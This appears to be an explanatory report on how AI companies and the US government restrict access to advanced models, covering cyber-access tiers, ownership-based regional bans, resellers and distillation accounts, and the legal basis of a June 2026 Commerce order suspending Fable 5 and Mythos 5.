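| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | OpenAI decides |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, controlled research into flaws | OpenAI decides; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
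| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Anthropic decides, with a target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Anthropic decides, with a target of two weeks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing attacks on systems such as power grids and flight operations | Anthropic reviews with the US government; up to 25 users |

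Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access without making them reapply for the models they already used. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to an outside body.

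### The White House request on GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the government also became involved in choosing OpenAI's customers. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI shared names with the government, which gave feedback.

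Accounts of the government's role differed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had told the government about the partners' participation and was limiting the release at the government's request. When OpenAI prepared to open the model to everyone, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official rejected that description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

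The official was right about the law. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the framework, developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI began its preview. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

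OpenAI could therefore have refused without breaking the executive order. Anthropic had no such choice two weeks earlier, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But OpenAI made its decision just after seeing this happen to a competitor, so its cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI said that cooperating offered the best path to a broad release within weeks. It also objected to making the process permanent, arguing that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

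The limit lasted about two weeks. After further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan were still worried about the precedent. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier described the government's approach as "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained that it had no consistent rules. The short delay suggests that officials weren't trying to keep GPT-5.6 off the market, but the complaint about rules still applies, since a company left off the list had no published criteria to cite. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel they have to follow the voluntary framework.

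No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require providers to vet customers before giving them access to models with advanced cyber skills. In September 2026 Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, all of which use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. He found that none of those thresholds created a duty about how people use a model once it is running. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but California's, for example, mainly covers publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. A provider might vet customers to meet a broader duty to reduce risk, but vetting would be its own choice of method.

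### How much of a head start defenders get

The main argument for vetting is that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. There is decent evidence that defenders can find flaws this way. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In its own tests before the launch, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

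The evidence that flaws are being fixed is weaker than the evidence that they are being found. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models like Mythos find, so the 10,000 discoveries are a poor measure of how much security has improved. Some partners were also using Mythos to write patches, but people still have to check each patch and install it on the affected machines. It is also unclear how many of these flaws attackers would have found in the meantime.

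The head start may also be short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while producing about a third as many tokens. It launched GPT-5.6 publicly only three months after Glasswing began. GPT-5.6 had its own filters and refusals, so the launch did not give attackers all of Mythos's abilities. But vetting by one company protects defenders only until another company's model, or an open-weight model, offers the same skills with weaker controls.

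A second advantage of vetting is that the provider can withdraw access. Anthropic can revoke an approved customer's access to Mythos as soon as it finds a violation. For a smaller breach, such as giving too many people Red Team Access, it suspends access for all the customer's workspaces until the customer is back within the limit. However, withdrawal can't undo what a customer has already learned, and any exploit the customer has written still works until somebody patches the flaw.

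### Who has to wait

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the true number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them. Large software companies were a sensible place to start, because fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system protects many people outside the programme. But those fixes don't cover flaws in a hospital's old custom software, which somebody would have to scan separately.

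Choosing who gets access also gives AI companies power over the cybersecurity market. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first partners, and their smaller rivals had reason to worry about falling behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also make money from the customers they admit. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in April, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It chose to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, but it still reviews applications and weighs factors such as an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community.

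Published criteria help, but they can favour established firms. To get Red Team Access, a small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certificates, and a recent work sample or client reference. This excludes a skilled team that set up less than a year ago. Defense Access is much easier to get, and Anthropic aims to review applications within two days, which is an improvement on months of lobbying.

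Foreign defenders have had a harder time getting access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got Mythos Preview only in the June expansion (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, a European grid operator would also have to undergo a review involving the US government, though Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need that tier.

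Defenders who gain access to these models may hesitate to rely on them. After the June restrictions, Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the British company IO, asked what it means for a business when a tool it depends on can be switched off overnight. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes other specialists who advise firms to plan for losing a model as they would for losing a cloud provider. The power to withdraw access benefits the provider but creates a risk for defenders who have done nothing wrong.

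### When the wrong people get in

Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. Within weeks of the Glasswing launch, a small group of outsiders was using Mythos Preview, partly through a contractor's access, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). The group had apparently not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). The episode shows that approving customers does not guarantee control over who uses the model.

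Both companies have since described stricter security rules. To limit the damage from stolen keys like those Storm-2139 used, Anthropic allows Defense Access customers only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key is useless unless the thief can also send requests from the customer's network.

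These rules do less against an approved employee who misuses the model or shares access with a friend. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. It also bans customers from reselling Daybreak access or passing it on to outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses its access to serve clients, and does not yet approve any product that lets those clients prompt the model directly. Such bans are hard to enforce because requests from an outsider using an approved account can look just like the customer's own.

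## Company bans on users in China, and the resellers that get around them

OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but many developers there used it anyway until the middle of 2024. That June, OpenAI emailed customers whose requests came from countries it did not serve to warn that it would start blocking this traffic on July 9. The block relied on network addresses, so it stopped any request that appeared to come from China, whoever sent it. A Chinese company could still use the API from an office in Singapore.

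Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, quickly offered developers free usage or help switching to the companies' models. Microsoft said its Azure OpenAI service for customers in China had not changed, so some Chinese businesses could keep using OpenAI's models by buying access from Microsoft.

### From location to ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's ban to organisations controlled by companies in places like China, wherever they operate, so it now covers a Chinese company's office in Singapore. The ban includes any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

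Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their leaders don't want to. It feared that these companies' subsidiaries abroad could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. It also worried about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model.

These arguments are much stronger for some customers than for others. A Chinese AI laboratory has an obvious reason to copy Claude, but the rule also excludes a Chinese toy manufacturer's Singapore sales office that wants help with its emails. Because the rule is this broad, Anthropic can apply it using ownership records, without judging each customer's intentions.

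The ban cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to an executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic had just announced that it was earning at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* noted that no major US AI company had excluded customers by majority ownership before.

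Whether a company crosses a 50% ownership threshold can depend on how indirect stakes are counted. Suppose a Chinese company owns 40% of a Singapore software firm and 45% of a Dubai holding company that owns the other 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives the Chinese company an indirect stake of 27%, for a total of 67%. When the US Treasury applies its sanctions, however, it counts an indirect stake only if the sanctioned party owns at least half of the company in between, so by that method the total would be 40%. Anthropic's announcement gives the threshold but not the method. It also covers control more generally, so Anthropic could still turn the firm away even at 40%.

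Headquarters location matters because large Chinese companies often have foreign shareholders. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, but its legal parent is a Cayman Islands company and its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment firm. A rule based only on the nationality of the ultimate shareholders could miss Tencent.

Anthropic revised its regional policy again, effective November 12, 2026. The policy now excludes any organisation that is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification, but its 2025 example mentioned only companies as owners. The new wording also clearly covers a Singapore firm personally owned by a founder in Shenzhen.

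The policy lists supported countries and excludes all others. Besides China and Russia, the excluded countries include Belarus, Iran, Venezuela and Myanmar, according to *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The report adds that the ban covers all of an excluded organisation's staff, wherever they are.

### What each check can reveal

To apply these rules, a provider has to work out where its customers are and who owns them. It has several kinds of evidence for this, but each is incomplete.

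| What the provider checks | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to start | A connection that passes through another country first |
| Payment details | Which country issued the card or bank account | Who is really paying, if the card belongs to someone else |
| Company registry | Where a customer registered, and often who its directors are | The shareholders, in countries that don't publish them |
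| Ownership documents | Who holds the majority of the shares | Informal control, or a sale after the check |
| Identity document | Who a person is, and their nationality | Where they live and whom they work for |
| A reseller's records | Whatever the reseller collects and passes on | Any customer the reseller leaves out or mislabels |

A provider can check the network address of every request because each check costs almost nothing and takes a fraction of a second. Tracing a customer's ownership through several countries may take a person hours, which is reasonable for a customer spending a million dollars a year but not for one spending $5. A company that wants to hide can therefore open a small account.

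A provider can also look for inconsistencies, such as an account with a Canadian card and steady connections from Shanghai. This works less well for accounts that claim to be in Singapore, which is in the same time zone as Beijing and where many people write in Chinese. A provider that flagged those accounts by working hours and language would mostly catch innocent Singaporeans.

In April 2026 Anthropic started asking some users for a government identity document and a selfie. A connection from an unsupported region or signs of unauthorised resale can trigger the request, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). By November 12 Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

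Some of those closures may have been mistakes. A Russian citizen wrote on Reddit that he lost his account immediately after uploading his Russian passport, although he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its services. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported similar complaints from Russians in Georgia and Armenia. One of these users published a letter in which Anthropic accused him of violating its usage policy but did not say how.

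The regional policy does not mention nationality, and Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out. Some users with Chinese passports lost access, one of them after passing an earlier check, while others kept using Claude, which counts against a simple ban on certain passports. Anthropic may also have had other evidence against the people who complained, and people who pass a check rarely post about it. But if a reviewer did treat a passport as proof of where someone lives, that was an error, and a letter that gives no specific reason makes such an error hard to appeal.

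### Subsidiaries, clouds and resellers

The ownership rule did not keep out all the large companies it covered. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant Group and TikTok's parent ByteDance, had been getting access to Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, as summarised in Chang (2026), *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of the cloud services and lists virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to start in another country, as another route. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

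Anthropic's regional policy is harder to enforce when customers buy Claude through a cloud company, because the cloud company signs them up. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* still bind customers and their users to the policy, and its *Usage Policy* covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. The *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "provide others (including end users) with access" in breach of the regional policy. Contracts can extend this duty through a chain of companies, but Anthropic still needs somebody closer to the customer to notice who owns the customer.

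The bans have little effect on unauthorised resellers. China has a large market for services that pass requests on to foreign models, known there as transfer stations. A Chinese developer can pay one locally without opening an account with the model's provider. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, which may be in a supported country and have unsuspicious payment details.

Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) that some of these services charge only 5 to 30% of the official price. A reseller that paid the official price would lose money on every request at those rates. Huxiu attributes the low prices to pools of cheap accounts. Anthropic's policy bans services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions, which is one way resellers can offer such prices, because subscriptions charge a flat fee rather than a price per token.

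Resellers can also sell cheaply by substituting a different model. Huxiu cites an audit in which resold APIs performed up to 47% worse than the official ones, and nearly 46% of identity tests failed to confirm that the model was the one advertised. Some people who think they are getting around the ban are therefore probably using a cheaper model, possibly a Chinese one. The size of the reseller market overstates how much access it provides to American models.

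From November 20, 2026, in response to resellers, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who runs a service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" to get the company's "prior review and approval". The rule would cover a reseller whose gateway lets customers send whatever they like to GPT-6. An app does not need approval just because it uses a model for its own features, so a chemistry tutoring app would be exempt.

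OpenAI's rule against selling direct access without approval does not mention China or ownership, but it makes enforcement easier. An unapproved reseller is already in violation, so OpenAI no longer has to prove that the reseller has customers in a banned country.

According to Huxiu, approved resellers must maintain safeguards consistent with OpenAI's, investigate possible violations, and coordinate so that a user banned from one service cannot move to another. These requirements would be difficult for b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, to meet. It has more than two million users and lets people log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. If b.ai bans a wallet, the same person can return with another. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change its service substantially or to give up OpenAI's models.

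Huxiu also argues that OpenAI could easily wipe out the resellers but leaves them alone because they reach small customers and can watch for distillation. This seems to overstate OpenAI's power, since a reseller with a pool of accounts can buy more when it loses some. Huxiu is more convincing when it suggests that approval could protect large, compliant gateways such as OpenRouter from smaller rivals. The approval clause gives no criteria that a small gateway could use to predict whether it would be approved.

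### Distillation through thousands of accounts

A laboratory that wants to copy a model needs many of its answers, and resellers are a convenient way to get them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting answers from Claude to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

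Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. Spread over a month, that would be about 22 a day, fewer than many programmers send. Even under the limit of 50 requests a minute on Anthropic's lowest API tier, an account could send all 667 in under 14 minutes.

A limit on each account would have to be very low to stop this copying, and it would affect ordinary customers first. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges in total, the service would have been useless to most paying customers, and the laboratories could still have collected the same 16 million answers with 160,000 accounts. Such a limit makes copying more expensive, since accounts take money and effort to create, but it doesn't limit the total number of answers the laboratories can collect.

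The number of requests per account also varied widely around the average. Anthropic linked only hundreds of accounts to Moonshot, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 requests each, which would have made them easier to spot. By contrast, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. It reported that some shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. This is better evidence than volume because unrelated customers are unlikely to match in all these ways. But where a reseller mixes copying requests with those of its other customers, closing the accounts also cuts off people who had no part in the copying.

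None of the three laboratories immediately responded to reporters' requests for comment. Outsiders could not check the figures because Anthropic did not publish the logs or technical details it had used to identify the laboratories. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were too few to have made much difference to its models. A laboratory could also produce that many by running a few large benchmarks several times to compare Claude with its own system, though this is a much less plausible explanation for MiniMax's 13 million.

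Other critics, including Elon Musk, accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. In 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge may weaken Anthropic's moral complaint, but it is irrelevant to whether the accounts existed or what they were for.

In mid-June Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distillation on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, so the ownership rule had already excluded it for nine months. If the accusation is correct, the rule gave Anthropic grounds to close the accounts but did not prevent Alibaba's affiliates from using them.

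Both companies also ban distillation directly, whoever does it. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's output without permission. OpenAI's policy covers only models meant as alternatives to its own. Its November version lists many prohibited ways of using OpenAI's models to help build one, such as writing training tasks, scoring the new model's answers or selecting its training data, even if someone else does the training. OpenAI says it is concerned that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

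These bans fit the problem more closely than the regional rules do, because they apply to an American start-up that copies Claude but not to the toy manufacturer. However, a provider can enforce them only after it detects copying, whereas it can refuse a Chinese subsidiary at sign-up. This is probably the best practical argument for the ownership rule, although the rule works only on companies that apply under their own names.

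### What the law required

US sanctions forbid American companies to provide most services to Iran, Cuba and North Korea, so some of this blocking was compulsory. But no US law appears to have required OpenAI to block Chinese traffic in July 2024, or Anthropic to turn away Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic referred to legal, regulatory and security risks in general terms and called on the government to adopt strong export controls, but it cited no law requiring an ownership test. The companies made the November 2026 changes by choice too. Chinese law also restricts access, since AI services for the public there must register with the authorities.

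Google and OpenAI made different choices from Anthropic. A July 2026 news report found that they were selling technology to "blacklisted" companies. *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026) reported that Google defended itself by pointing to its safeguards. Safeguards can limit what a customer does with a model, but they don't address the objection that the customer should not have it at all.

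Whether such sales are legal depends partly on which blacklist a company is on. The Commerce Department's Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before sending controlled goods or technology to the companies it names. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing. Foreign subsidiaries are legally separate companies, and for many years the Entity List did not automatically cover them. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list to companies at least 50% owned by those on it, but that November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Whether answering a request over an API counts as an export was also unsettled, and the government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had just made the question urgent.

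OpenAI's usage policies contain no ownership test like Anthropic's, so OpenAI may accept a Singapore subsidiary that Anthropic turns away. In that case, Anthropic loses the revenue and the subsidiary still gets a model of similar ability.

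## The June 2026 US order cutting off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

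### From the letter to the return

Lutnick's order covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

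Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable after this letter.

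Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 came back on July 1, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown.

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it gave the date as July 1, offered the model "to users globally" and mentioned no nationality check. Some websites had wrongly reported that the model returned on June 18, or that users had to prove their nationality to get it back. On June 18 four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the model's "continued unavailability", and it was still offline on June 24, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick's letter of June 26 left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

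The shutdown was fast because Commerce had to contact only one company, and Anthropic had nothing to recover from its customers, none of whom had a copy of the model. A safety recall of a physical product can take months and still miss many buyers. But to comply this quickly, Anthropic also had to cut off people the order did not cover.

### Nationality as a test for access

US export law treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. Lutnick's order also applied to destinations, so a user's location mattered. If using a model counts as exporting it, which is doubtful, the order would have sorted users as follows.

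| User | Needs a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago | No | Not a foreign person, and nothing leaves the country |
| Indian citizen in Chicago with a green card | No | Permanent residents are not foreign persons |
| Indian citizen in Chicago on a work visa | Yes | The law treats the access as an export to India |
| Canadian citizen in Toronto | Yes | Export to Canada |
| US citizen working in Paris | Apparently yes | The order covered every destination |

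An IP address can usually show whether a user is in Toronto or Chicago, but not whether an Indian citizen in Chicago has a green card. Two colleagues there, one with a green card and one without, may even share an API key. Anthropic had started asking some users for identity documents in April, but an Indian passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. The company would also have needed immigration papers, for a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people.

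Even an accurate check of who was foreign would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If it had screened, say, 100 million foreign users and wrongly admitted 0.1% of them, 100,000 people would have had forbidden access, and each could have been a violation. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason to switch the service off rather than rely on screening.

The problem is worse for customers who build products on the API. For example, Anthropic does not know who uses a chemistry tutoring app built on its API, so the app's owner would have to ask every student for proof of nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for this purpose.

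Two weeks later, Commerce adopted a more workable test when it approved named organisations and allowed their foreign employees to have access. This was practical for Mythos 5 because its users were organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. It would have been far harder for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for.

### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, normally works from published rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Their legal basis is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter checks the rules to see whether its product is on a control list and whether the buyer or destination requires a licence.

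BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It is private and takes effect without public notice or a chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before it published a broader rule. A letter covering every foreign person in the world was new.

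One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the agency require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain military-intelligence users or serve certain military-intelligence purposes. The regulation names such users in ten countries, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic would have been unlikely to obtain licences for individual customers.

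The regulation concerns military intelligence in ten countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to a bank in Toronto. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground. Lutnick could answer that the regulation also covers diversion, since a Russian intelligence officer would more likely use a front company or a reseller in a permitted country than open an account from Moscow in the GRU's name. This is a fair point, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that spies find useful. The diversion argument also does little to explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company already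 knew.

The other provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". Under this section (*Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*), the President and several agencies first identify technologies that are essential to national security, through a process that must include public notice and comment. Commerce then controls the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and may begin with interim controls, such as informing a company that it needs a licence. An expert quoted in a Reuters report, carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said Commerce had never used this power before.

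It is doubtful that Commerce followed these steps in order. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in the June 18 letter whether the department had complied with the process before it identified the models as an emerging technology (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and argued that none was necessary, because BIS issues "is informed" letters under a different procedure from licences.

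Kessler's answer covers who has to approve a letter, but not how Commerce can use section 4817 to control a technology that no interagency process has identified. The plain wording of the section doesn't seem to allow this. Commerce could argue that Congress provided interim controls because the full process is slow, but under the statute even those controls apply to technologies that the process has identified. The military-intelligence regulation does not depend on this process, so Commerce could lose the argument about section 4817 and still defend the letter.

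Commerce needed a further rule to reach foreign nationals inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Iranian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Iran.

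### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both legal grounds assume that a person who uses Fable 5 receives something Commerce can control. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, three days after the shutdown, Rozenshtein (2026) asked whether the government was trying to control the model's weights, the dangerous answers it might give, or all access to the running model.

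The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic keeps Fable 5's weights on servers that it or a cloud partner controls, so a rule about weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The administration had also abandoned an earlier rule that put model weights on the control list.

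Access is harder to fit into the law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release requires either an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a prompt and its answer reveal neither the weights, nor the architecture, nor the source code. Similarly, an airline passenger benefits from a jet engine without learning how to build one. When BIS wrote the current definition, it explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

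Past practice supports this view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS published advisory opinions on cloud services, and companies have relied on them to treat remote use of software as outside export controls, provided the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the agency's website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubts about a power an agency already has.

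The Harvard Law Review essay also compares access to Fable 5 with sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The essay reasons that if the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, then the chance that someone could copy Fable 5 through its answers shouldn't make access a release either. This argument helps only with foreign users inside the United States, because the exclusion appears only in the deemed-export clause. For a user in Toronto, Commerce would rely on a separate clause about sending an item out of the country, which would be difficult to apply because Anthropic sends out an answer and keeps the model.

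Commerce would probably cite the risk of distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, so it can hardly call the risk theoretical. But distillation takes a huge number of answers, and the copy has different weights. A Canadian programmer who asks Fable 5 to fix a bug isn't copying the model. The risk supports action against customers who appear to be distilling, but it is a much weaker reason to ban everyone abroad. It also doesn't match Lutnick's stated worry, since a spy agency can use a model to find software flaws without copying it.

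Rozenshtein's suggestion about answers does not depend on whether a user receives the model. Export law defines technology, roughly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building controlled equipment for a cyberattack, the answer itself might count as technology, and sending it to a foreign user would clearly be a written exchange.

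The Harvard Law Review essay identifies two problems with applying this theory to the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone make. He also acted before any such answers existed, so the rule that potential access is not a release applies again. Rozenshtein thought the case for a blanket ban would depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked. If they reliably stopped dangerous answers, foreign users would almost never receive controlled technology, but if they were easy to defeat, the government would have a better case for blocking those users in advance.

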